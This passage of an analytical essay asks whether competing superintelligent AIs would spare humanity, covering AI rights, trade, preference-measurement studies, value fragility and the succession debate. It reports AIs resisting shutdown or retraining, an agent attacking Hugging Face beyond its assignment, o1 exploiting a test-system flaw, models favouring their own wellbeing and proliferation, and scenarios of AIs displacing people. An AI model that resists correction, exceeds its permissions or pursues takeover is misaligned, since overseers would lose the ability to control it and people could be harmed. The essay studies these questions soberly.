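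Other simulators might reward ruthlessness instead. If *r* is the probability of such a test, the AI should spare us only if *s* − *r* is greater than *e*. Turchin thinks the benefits of preserving us are greater than the risks, but that is hard to establish for simulators we have never observed.

The AI might also not care what happens in a simulation. A machine that wants real paperclips can't make any in a simulated world, so it loses nothing if someone switches it off there. It should then act as if its world were real, because its choice affects the number of real paperclips only if that world is real. Nelson's promise would have to include a reward in real paperclips for good behaviour.

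Finally, an AI that acted on such small probabilities would be easy to exploit, because anyone could promise it an enormous reward. Turchin tries to prevent this by telling future AIs to regard all later prophets as false. He also declares that at least one of several extraordinary claims about himself is true, among them that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation. In an AI society, rivals would have good reason to make similar claims, and a lineage that believed them would give away its resources. Selection would therefore favour AIs that ignored improbable promises and threats, including those that people had made to protect themselves.

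### Reasoning backwards

Yudkowsky and Soares object to how people arrive at these arguments. People start with a pleasant outcome, in which AIs keep us around, and then look for a reason an AI might want it. If they started with what the AI wanted and looked for the most efficient way to get it, they would hardly ever arrive at a civilisation of happy, healthy, free humans, because for almost any purpose something else would work better.

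This might explain why such different arguments all reach the same conclusion, although an argument can be sound even if its author badly wanted it to be. Turchin hopes that many weak reasons will add up to a strong one. If each of his forty reasons had a 1% chance of persuading an AI, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed about a third of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because an AI that can replace humans as workers can probably replace them as advisers and repair crews too. Turchin estimates a chance of around 1% that his message, or a better one like it, would make an unsafe AI safer.

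In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), Miller cautiously estimates humanity's chance of survival at between 10% and 40%. He thinks our best hope is that even AIs that don't share our goals will see some practical benefit in keeping us.

Yudkowsky and Soares overstate their case when they say that an AI would bother keeping us only if we were the best way for it to achieve something it wants. That is a fair test for an AI deciding what to create, but humans already exist, and an AI might leave them where they are because removing them would be more trouble than it is worth. Similarly, a town may keep an old bridge that nobody would build today, because it still carries traffic and a new one would be expensive.

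Turchin's advice to young AIs is therefore among the arguments that hold up best. He tells them that attacking humanity would make people more determined to switch them off, and that they could protect themselves better by becoming hard to destroy. The argument from trade also holds, as long as people can sell something worth more than their land. So does the argument from fear of a test, for an AI that believes it might be in one. The first two arguments depend on people's remaining strength and usefulness, which would decline if machines kept improving.

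### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein want to change the law while humans still have that strength. An AI is currently the property of the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and the company could have a system whose goals overlap by 80%, the company has good reason to switch the first AI off or retrain it. An AI that can plan ahead has good reason to resist, because it won't achieve its goals if the company does either.

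Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Humans get the first number in each cell, and AIs get the second.

| | AIs: attack | AIs: ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans: attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans: ignore AIs** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

As in the earlier arms race, both sides attack, and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000.

An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to have humans switch them off arbitrarily. In the model, humans would then exploit AIs less harshly and give up part of the 5,000 they get from exploiting them. The AIs would need more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans would need to keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Giving the AIs 1,500 and keeping 3,500 would meet both conditions. But if exploiting AIs were worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would meet both.

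The AIs might not believe the promise, because humans would gain by breaking it. If people expected AIs to become stronger, they would also have a reason to attack before that happened. Salib and Goldstein say these problems arise because such rights make AIs better off only by making humans worse off.

They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as corporations can. Contracts let both sides gain. Suppose a seller has something worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who offers 3 for it. The seller would gain 2 from the sale and the buyer 3, but without a court, either could take what the other hands over and give nothing in return. Fearing this, they may not trade. With a court, the cheat would have to pay damages, so both do better by keeping the bargain.

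Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AIs would soon gain more by trading with each other than either side could seize by force. People might, for example, exchange computing power for a cure for cancer. Courts could enforce billions of such bargains, even though they couldn't enforce a treaty against extermination, because no humans would be left to sue if AIs broke it. Salib and Goldstein compare this trade to trade between countries, which may make war between them less likely.

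Extending their table shows how much trade would make peace worthwhile. Let *T* be what each side expects to gain from all future trade, and suppose that an attack by either side ends the trade. Peace is then worth 3,000 + *T* to each side, and a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, so peace is the better choice if *T* is more than 2,000. If each side gained 100 a year, the trade would have to last more than twenty years. Even then, each side would have to trust the other, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by staying peaceful.

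If AIs expected to need nothing from humans after ten years, *T* would be only 1,000, and they would gain by attacking now. Humans who realised this would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans will have something to sell for longer than many expect, because they may remain better than AIs at some tasks and keep a comparative advantage in others. They also compare humans to the small fish that swim safely into a predator's mouth to clean its teeth. But the predator can't clean its own teeth, whereas AIs might learn to do whatever humans do for them. If both sides can trade freely, comparative advantage guarantees that *T* is more than zero, but not that it reaches 2,000.

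Salib and Goldstein also consider the objection that AIs would use their new rights to become more powerful, and so more dangerous. They answer that AIs with rights would have something to lose. Punishment can't deter an AI that already expects humans to switch it off, but the threat of a fine can deter an AI that owns property. Governments could then also impose duties on AIs, such as a duty not to commit fraud.

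A fine works only if somebody can collect it. Human police might not be able to seize anything from an AI lineage that ran the power grid. Other lineages could, and they would have reason to uphold contracts and property because they would need both to trade with one another. But they would need a further reason to protect human property. Humans would be in a better position if AIs had developed under a single law for everyone, because the AIs would then have to change the law to exclude humans, and any lineage that feared being excluded next might object.

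Even if AIs obeyed the law perfectly, it would protect only what people owned. A family that owned a farm could refuse to sell it, or sell it to an AI for a fortune. A family that rented its home and lived on wages could lose the home to a higher bidder and the wages to a cheaper worker, without anyone breaking a contract.

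## Values learned from human data, and whether a little care is enough

A family with no land to sell and no work to offer would depend on AIs that cared about it for its own sake. Competition seems unlikely to create that kind of care from nothing, but developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing before the models start competing.

### What training passes on

A language model begins by learning to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model so that the token the author wrote becomes a little more probable. Over billions of documents, the model picks up whatever helps it predict the text. It can't predict well how a woman in a novel will react to her brother's broken promise without some representation of promises, brothers and resentment.

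Developers then train the model on human judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that people could never rate enough answers to teach a model everything this way. The model learns most of what it knows, including what it knows about values, through prediction, and the ratings affect how it uses that knowledge.

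Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is". A model will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong", because that is how people write. He concludes that language models give ethical answers by default. That may be true when a question has one respectable answer. But people also write crime novels, propaganda and advice on burglary, and a model that predicts these well must have learned how people lie and kill.

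A model can therefore know a value without holding it, just as a con artist may understand trust better than his victims do. Here, a model holds a value if the value affects what it does in many situations, including ones where it would gain by ignoring the value. The agent that attacked Hugging Face noted that this was outside its assignment but carried on, so it knew the rule without following it.

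### Making models choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models many pairs of these events and asked which one they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each model saw each pair in both orders, so that a bias towards one letter would cancel out.

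They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a spread *σ*(*x*), because models don't always answer the same way. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*(*x*)² + *σ*(*y*)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* averages one unit more than *y* and both have a spread of half a unit, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time. If the numbers also predict choices that nobody used to fit them, the model's preferences are coherent.

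Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest almost never preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also acted on their rankings to some extent, naming their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time when asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. Larger models' rankings were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. The first lineages in an AI society might therefore share many preferences, including any that their makers didn't intend.

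Some of the preferences were alarming. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

utility of saving *N* lives = *a* log *N* + *b*,

and worked out how many lives in one country were worth one in another. GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The exact ratios depend heavily on the curve. Going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred, so a moderate preference for one country can become a tenfold exchange rate.

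Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, but also to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Many models moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs like themselves multiplied. If that preference affected behaviour, selection would strengthen it. Mazeika and colleagues call this part of their study preliminary and don't claim that current models actively resist having their values changed.

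### How firm the preferences are

The forced choice may have created some of these rankings. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a rating scale. The model favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time when it was given one.

That result weakens but doesn't refute the claim that GPT-4o has a settled ranking of nationalities. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny such a preference if asked outright. A person who insists that all applicants are equal may still favour some when there is only one job to give. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

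In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences stay the same across tasks. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choices between 50 outcomes while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task at all. The overall ranking hardly changed, and the average correlation between contexts was 0.96. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was about two and a half times the lowest. Preferences about human life and self-preservation were among the less stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

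Even a stable preference may not motivate a model to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, which predicted about 94% of new choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country, if the model's entry won. A panel of AI judges compared pairs of entries without knowing about the promised outcomes.

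| First prompt compared with second | How often judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|
| Prize funds something the model ranks high, rather than low | 51% |
| Prompt urges the model to do its best, rather than not | 77% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class", rather than "skilled" | 61% |
| Prize funds something harmful, rather than no stated cause | 41% |

Urging the models on improved their work, so they were capable of doing better. But offering them what they said they preferred made no detectable difference. The harmful causes did make a difference, and Zhou and Ackerman had picked these because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them. Perhaps deliberately trained values affect what models do, while preferences picked up by accident appear mainly when someone asks about them. However, the experiment measured only writing quality, and Zhou and Ackerman cite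 earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations.

Other measures also agree only partly. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a study by Ren and colleagues, who asked 42 models to compare past conversations instead of imaginary events. Larger models again gave more coherent answers, but the correlation between those comparisons and the models' reports of their own state averaged only 0.47.

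An AI might therefore rank human survival very high in a questionnaire but do little to help humans survive. Present models clearly have something like human preferences, but the evidence that those preferences would govern how an independent AI acts is much weaker.

### Preferences with nothing to protect

Heylighen thinks language models have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. Living things have to keep rebuilding their own bodies, and natural selection has eliminated those that didn't act to stay alive. An animal's sense of good and bad comes from this need to stay alive. For example, it spits out a bitter berry because its ancestors evolved a taste that warned them of poison. A language model produces answers for people, and it doesn't try to restore its power supply if the electricity fails. Heylighen concludes that language models have no reason to dominate or exterminate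 us.

Heylighen says that a model's acquired preferences do not persist outside interactions with users the way biological values do. If he is right, the same is true of any care for humans a model has learned. An AI society might have no users, and an AI with no drive of its own to harm people might also have no drive to keep caring about them.

His reasoning implies that the evidence against him would be AIs that take steps to keep themselves running, pursue goals that no user gave them, or multiply according to how well they survive. The experiments that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite, in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, are early and weak evidence of this. An AI society would provide much stronger evidence, because its lineages would have to earn their electricity and would lose copies when they couldn't pay. By Heylighen's own theory, AIs that had competed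 for long enough would acquire inherent values, and perhaps the desire for dominance that he attributes to natural selection.

He also argues that a mind devoted to one goal couldn't be very intelligent. A 60-move chess game with about 30 options per move can be played in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, and the real world has far more possibilities. No computer can check them all, so an intelligent mind needs many values to judge what is relevant. A machine that cared only about paperclips would get stuck listing possible obstacles, from termites to sunspots. Language models learned their values from us.

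But the chess program Stockfish beats every human player without checking all those sequences, and its only goal is to win. A planner needs shortcuts, but they don't have to be human values. Heylighen could answer that chess, unlike the world, has fixed rules. Machines that learn their shortcuts from human writing may well learn some human values along with them, but a later generation could learn from experience or from other machines instead.

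### How precise the care has to be

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that even if AIs kept most of the values they learned from us, that might not be enough to make the future good. He imagined a mind that had every human value except boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about. It could fill the future with the sensation of making discoveries while nobody discovered anything. Yudkowsky claimed that losing any one of several values would ruin the future, not that losing any value at all would.

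Whether he is right depends partly on how values combine. Suppose a good future has 20 ingredients, and one disappears completely. If the value of the future is the average of its ingredients, the future is still 95% as good. If the value is their product, the future is worth nothing. When all 20 survive at 95% strength, the average is 95% but the product is about 36%. Human values probably combine in both ways. A world without music would still contain many good lives, whereas love and achievement might mean little in a world where everyone had the same experience forever.

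Whether a little care is enough also depends on who designs the future. In Yudkowsky's examples, one mind remakes everything to suit its own values. An AI that lacked boredom but left people alone wouldn't make their lives repetitive, because they would get bored and do something else. This is the best reason to think a wide range of AI values would be good enough. An AI that wants people to be able to live by their own values may not need an accurate copy of those values, though it would need to get that one value right.

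Heylighen offers another reason for optimism. Language models learned from people who disagreed with one another, so they have many values that limit each other. If one were missing, others might partly make up for it. A mind without boredom might still move on from an experience out of curiosity or to see a friend.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the target is narrow because far more possible outcomes lack a flourishing human civilisation than include one. That is true, but training on human text doesn't pick an outcome at random. Results from Trhlik and colleagues suggest that today's models hit a broad target better than a narrow one. The models reliably rank curing a disease above a nuclear war, but the rates at which they trade some lives against others change with the task. Such errors might matter little when an AI is deciding whether to leave a town alone, but they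 would matter a great deal if it were deciding what to build with a galaxy's resources.

### The price of sunlight

If sparing humans took very few resources, an AI might do it even if it cared about us only slightly. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius *D* is the distance from the Sun, and the Earth blocks a disc of radius *R*. Its share of the light is therefore

π*R*² / (4π*D*²) = (*R* / 2*D*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

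An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and lose only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's power.

Christiano made an argument of this kind in 2023, in comments on two posts by Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?* and *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He reasoned that people often care somewhat about weaker creatures that already exist, and that AIs shaped by human data might care a little too. Even if an AI gave one part in a trillion of its concern to respecting the preferences of weak agents, that might be enough to keep people alive.

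Soares doubted that any care an AI had for people would be for what they actually want. Human kindness came from a particular evolutionary history, and a machine with a different history could have drives that only partly resemble it. If the machine were powerful enough to choose the best way to satisfy such a drive, it would probably choose something other than leaving existing people to live as they liked. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong copy of a later essay by Yudkowsky, suggests that the AI might, for example, fill space with tiny molecular smiles or lock people in a "pleasuredome".

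An AI that cares slightly about people could also be slightly cruel. Another commenter asks why an AI with a trillionth part kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth part pleasure in watching its enemies suffer. According to the commenter, Christiano answered that he was discussing only whether an AI would care so little about people that it used them for their atoms, and had set aside spiteful AIs. That limits his claim considerably, because human writing is full of spite as well as kindness.

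Several commenters complained that Yudkowsky's 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, ignored Christiano's argument. But its comparison with Bernard Arnault, who could afford to give a stranger $77, suggests why slight care might not be enough. If Arnault gave away his whole fortune in gifts of $77, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. An AI with many slight concerns might likewise run out of sunlight before it got to humanity.

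A commenter replies that Arnault does give to charity, perhaps $100 million in all, though he chooses the causes. Another commenter imagines an AI called GPT-100 refusing to spare the Earth because every GPT-99 would then want a planet too. The best answer to this is probably that humans already exist, so the AI has to decide what to do with them, whereas it can ignore most of the things it might create. One commenter compares this to a businessman who takes over a small company that earns its founder $77 a year and builds it into a fortune. If the founder asks him to keep paying her the $77 so that she doesn't starve, her request is more persuasive than a stranger's.

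### Caring a little and caring enough

Even if an AI devotes one part in a trillion of its power to humans, that may be too little to save the Earth. The Earth receives about 450 trillionths of the Sun's power, so the AI would have to control about 450 stars like the Sun before a trillionth of its power equaled the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

It could keep people alive in some other way much sooner. A trillionth of the Sun's power is about 380 terawatts, or nearly 48 kilowatts for each of eight billion people, nearly 480 times what a human body uses. An AI that cared slightly about people might therefore move everyone into space habitats and dismantle the Earth. But people would also need air, food and shelter, which a commenter points out would no longer be freely available. In the commenter's example, an AI that would pay a dollar to save someone won't save them if a place in a habitat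 costs much more than that.

An AI that cares slightly about people might not use even a trillionth of its power for them. If it valued each additional unit of a thing as much as the last, it would put all its power into whichever use gave the most value, like the merged mind that made only paperclips, and people could receive nothing.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that sparing us would still take some resources, even if very few, so an AI would need a reason to do it. He adds that if we could give it one, we wouldn't need the Solar System to be large for it to spare us. Eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

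### Slight care among competitors

An AI might also leave us alone because it was easygoing and had no use for a whole star. Yudkowsky doubts that such AIs would last. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also favours persistence. In 2024, OpenAI tested its model o1 on a computer security exercise whose target program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and made it output the answer. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to save itself trouble. Competition would probably favour AIs that took whatever they could use, so humans would need AIs that wanted to spare them.

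Wanting to spare them would be a handicap, and its size depends on what the AI wants. Suppose a lineage always gives up 4.5 parts in ten billion of its resources, however large it becomes. It keeps losing ground to a rival that gives up nothing, as the lineage growing by 9% did to the one growing by 10% in the earlier example. But it would take about 1.5 billion cycles to fall to half the rival's size, or about 30 million years if a cycle took a week.

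A lineage that only wants to spare the Earth is better off, because the Earth doesn't get bigger as the lineage grows. Suppose its resources grow by 10% a cycle, after it has set aside a fixed amount for humans. If that amount is a fraction *c* of what it starts with, its size relative to a rival that spares nothing eventually approaches

1 − *c*(1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …) = 1 − 11*c*.

| Share of its starting resources set aside each cycle | Eventual size relative to the rival |
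|---|---|
| 4.5 parts in ten billion | Smaller by about 5 parts in a billion |
| 1% | 89% |
| 5% | 45% |
| About 9.1% or more | The lineage never grows |

By this calculation, slight care for one planet could survive competition almost indefinitely once AIs had the whole Sun to use. The difficulty comes earlier, while AIs are confined to the Earth and sparing people takes a much larger share of their resources. An AI that cared just enough to give up a billionth of its resources wouldn't give up 5%. An AI that cared enough to give up 5% would need something to offset the disadvantage against its rivals, such as payments from humans or a law that bound the rivals too.

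Slight care could also disappear by accident, without any AI deciding against us. Even a one-in-a-million chance of successors losing it in each cycle would have more than 2,000 times the effect of selection against giving up 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI simplifying its own goals might delete a concern that rarely affected its decisions. Competition might also remove something the care depended on, as happened with accuracy in the market that charged agents for every token.

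Finally, an AI society divides any care for the Earth among many owners. Suppose ten lineages each control about a tenth of the Sun's power, and each would give up a billionth of its share to save the Earth. Together they would give up about a billionth of the Sun's power, which is more than twice what reaches the Earth. But each lineage's contribution would be only a tenth of that, too little to buy the Earth's sunlight from an eleventh lineage that had claimed it and didn't care about the Earth. A singleton that cared just as little as the ten do would let the sunlight through. The ten lineages would have to agree to contribute together, and each would prefer that the others did it.

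## Whether a world of AIs without humans would be worth having

Suppose the ten lineages never agree to save the Earth, the eleventh takes the Earth's sunlight, and the last people die. The AIs then settle thousands of stars. They prove theorems, honour their contracts and build things no human could have imagined. How good or bad this future would be depends partly on which good things can exist without humans.

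Some goods clearly need humans, such as the lives of people now alive and a father's relationship with his daughter. An AI could perform a Welsh hymn perfectly, but there would be no chapel full of Welsh people singing it. Other goods may need only a conscious mind. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, and if an AI could enjoy the hymn, its pleasure might matter as much as a person's.

Some things might be valuable even if nobody is conscious. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), knowledge, feats of engineering and complex systems may be valuable in themselves. Almost any agent, even an AI that cared only about growth, would produce some of these in pursuit of its other goals. But an agent that valued them for their own sake would probably produce far more. Competing AIs might stop doing mathematics once new theorems no longer helped them win.

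### Companies with nobody in them

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warns of a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. The unconscious modules he described in 2004 would form such a society.

A commenter replying to Millidge's talk makes a similar point about corporations, which have identities and reputations and can make agreements. The commenter values these traits because they help people coordinate, but doesn't care about any corporation for its own sake and thinks a world containing only corporations would be dead. A society of machines might also have something like trust, affection and play, but nobody able to appreciate them.

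The comparison shows that even if Millidge is right about cooperation among AIs, the resulting society could be worthless. It doesn't show that the AIs would be unconscious, because a corporation without people has nothing in it that thinks, whereas an AI would do its own thinking and might be conscious.

Some people might value the AIs' society even if no AI was conscious. Carlsmith imagines a market in which two unconscious agents, one that wants staples and one that wants paperclips, make excellent trades and build new factories. Anyone who thinks it is good for agents of any kind to get what they want could approve of this market. But a person who cares about conscious beings would want to know whether those beings had any money, because a market provides goods only to those who can pay.

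Consciousness alone may not be enough either. In an interview published by Qureshi and Wiblin, a speaker describes an imaginary creature fixed to the sea floor. It has no thoughts or emotions, and its only experience is an occasional faint impression of brightness. The speaker thinks it's reasonable to say that what happens to this creature matters no more than what happens to an otherwise identical one with no experience. A galaxy full of such creatures would contain consciousness but might have almost no value.

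### What power-maximisers would be like

Carlsmith asks what would be left if selection kept favouring power-maximisers, which want growth and resources for their own sake. People usually expect one efficient design to spread everywhere and leave nothing of value, but the result could also be worse than nothing. Someone replying to Christiano points out that pain evolved in many kinds of animals, so it may be the simplest way to steer behaviour. AIs that didn't care about suffering might therefore build workers that suffered.

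But power-maximisers would go on learning and becoming more intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit rivals. Carlsmith asks how closely the things we care about are tied to these abilities. Two things that usually go together can stop doing so when selection favours only one of them. For example, tall people tend to be heavier, but the tallest person in the world isn't the heaviest.

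Consciousness might survive if it arises in any mind that can model itself and the world and reflect on its own thoughts. Power-maximisers would need these abilities, so their world might contain a lot of consciousness. Carlsmith regards this as an open question because nobody understands consciousness well enough. He is more doubtful about pleasure. If pleasure is just getting what one wants, power-maximisers would sometimes feel it, but an agent could perhaps pursue its goals without enjoying anything.

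Some people hope that beauty would survive because efficient things are often beautiful. A gazelle is graceful partly because its ancestors had to run from predators. Carlsmith replies that missiles aren't very beautiful and factories are only all right. Cooperation would probably last in some form, since it often benefits those who cooperate, but it wouldn't have to extend to the weak.

A world of competing AIs might also be less uniform than people fear. A universe of paperclips seems bad partly because every piece of it is the same. Competitors that kept adapting to one another might produce as much variety as a rainforest, as Millidge's example of plankton suggests, though they would also keep fighting. Carlsmith thinks people might feel about such a world much as they feel about nature, which some find wonderful and others appalling.

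An audience member suggested that the AIs might develop good things that humans have never thought of. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible, but said that any specific thing is unlikely to appear unless something connects it with power. The French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed in such a connection. He saw evolution as progress towards God, and was confident that no asteroid would end it early. Carlsmith doesn't share this faith. He thinks a world of power-maximisers might be all right, but that the chance it would be terrible is high enough to justify some limits on competition.

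### When an AI would be a good successor

In 2018, Christiano asked under what conditions an AI that didn't share human goals would still be morally valuable. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

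That is a demanding standard, and one commenter gives a reason to make it stricter. If humans died out without leaving an AI behind, aliens might eventually use this part of the universe, whereas an expanding AI would get there before them. Let *a* be the value of what the aliens would do. The successor then has to be worth more than

0.9 + 0.1*a*,

or 0.95 if the aliens would do half as well as an aligned AI. An expanding AI with no moral value would be worse than extinction.

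Christiano's main example is a simulated Earth. People would run the simulation until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, and then hand the real world over to it. Its members might look nothing like us, but they would have a history of families, rivals and friends. Anyone happy to hand the world over to them cares more about that kind of history than about human bodies.

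People could also test how the creatures treat strangers. Christiano suggests freeing them with the same probability that they would free another civilisation in their position. This approach wouldn't reward indiscriminate generosity, because a civilisation that gave control to just anyone might give it to somebody terrible. A critic thinks predicting what an alien society would do might be as hard as aligning an AI.

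An AI can deserve kindness without being a good successor to humanity. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* distinguishes being morally valuable from being a moral patient, which is something others can wrong or benefit. Christiano thinks what an AI wants matters much more than what it feels. If an AI wanted to make an object that happened to be conscious, he would still expect little valuable experience to result, because nobody would be trying to make the experience good. The same doubt applies to Carlsmith's hope that power-maximisers might be conscious as a side effect of being clever.

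Christiano guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25% of the value that people would lose by failing to align AI. He added that further thought could lower this estimate to zero or raise it above 90%.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people who expect very little value from unaligned AIs are often imagining a paperclip maximiser. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts, so he sees little reason to consider them less deserving of life and liberty. The first AIs in an AI society might well share those concepts because they learned from human writing. But an AI can understand a moral concept without acting on it, and competition could change what later generations want.

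### The case for welcoming succession

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AIs or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel: no government or consensus directs humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at human-level intelligence, and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

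Patel accepted all four, but they don't show that the result would be good, as Sutton agrees. Sutton welcomes it for other reasons. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AIs will be able to design other AIs deliberately. He considers this one of the great transitions in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. In the abstract for his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in what the AIs achieve.

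Sutton also thinks humanity's record is poor, and that people shouldn't feel entitled to control the future just because they were here first. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. Daniel Faggella, who interviewed him for a series on the "worthy successor", asks in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* how people should define and create such a successor.

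Patel replied that kinship isn't enough. The Nazis were human, but people would still worry if they learned that the next generation would be Nazis. A Russian who disliked the tsar had good reason to ask what would replace him before supporting a revolution. Patel compared making AIs to bringing up children. Parents shouldn't plan their children's whole lives, but they can teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that there are universal values everyone could agree to teach.

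Hanson also thinks people worry too much about change, since each generation's values have differed from those of its ancestors. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz recounts a conversation in which Hanson predicts that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances, whatever those are. When another speaker says she fears AIs that want only profit, Hanson replies that people already want profit. She answers that people want it mainly as a means to other things, such as being liked. She would be happy to like different foods in the future, but wouldn't want to stop enjoying food.

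Her distinction also applies to the distant past. A commenter on Christiano's essay imagines a cave dweller who pities us because we have no caves or campfires. But houses give better shelter than caves, so we have changed the means and kept the end. Another commenter replies that our difference from cave dwellers is tiny compared with our difference from minds that people can copy and redesign. History shows that values can change a great deal among creatures with human brains, but it gives little evidence about what happens once the brains change too.

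### The people already here

Even if AIs' lives would be wonderful, it doesn't follow that people should give up theirs. A doctor may not kill a patient to create two happier people. The patient has a claim not to be killed, and the happiness of the other two doesn't cancel it. One commenter makes the same point by asking how we would react to someone who said it would be good to replace everyone in China with robots.

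This objection is to killing people or driving them out, not to a future without humans. It wouldn't apply if everyone alive lived out a good life and chose to leave the world to AIs, though some people might still mourn the end of humanity. Another commenter feels much more loyalty to everyone now alive than to the human species and its descendants. Someone with that view might accept a future of AIs but reject almost any violent route to it.

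Sutton himself says that change should be voluntary. That condition would rule out the takeover of the Earth in the opening example. It might also rule out much slower changes, since a family that loses its home to a higher bidder hasn't agreed to leave the world to anyone.

AIs might also have moral claims. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid mistreating them without also creating AIs that threaten humanity. Shaping an AI's values to suit us could wrong the AI, but not shaping them could endanger people. This is a reason to be careful about making such AIs.

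A flourishing AI civilisation would also gain very little by killing people. Once AIs could use the rest of the Sun's power, even someone who cared only about total happiness would have little reason to want humans gone.

### Whether evolution discredits human values

Human values came partly from natural selection, which favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it is right. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that this origin undermines our values. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that somebody gave her a pill to make her believe it. Her belief might still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

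If selection worked on our values like the pill, we might have no good reason to hold those either, and so perhaps no good reason to preserve them. But the argument wouldn't favour the values of competing AIs. Selection among AIs would reward growth, just as selection among our ancestors rewarded having descendants, and neither has any obvious connection with moral truth. AIs trained on human writing would also have inherited some of the values in doubt.

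The argument has less force if moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. Nobody thinks those rules are mistaken because a different history would have produced different ones. But Dale and Saad warn that this view of morality doesn't protect every value. Suppose that what is right depends on what people would believe after full reflection, and someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If reflecting on where that belief came from would lead people to drop it, the belief is mistaken even on this view.

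Arguments against particular values are more plausible than an attack on all values. The philosopher François Jaquet argues that our belief in the special importance of our own species comes from tribal instincts. Dale and Saad suggest that a bias against digital minds might have a similar origin, in the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors. If so, people should be less confident that a human's pain matters more than the same pain in a machine. But the human's pain would still matter, and so would a person's death.

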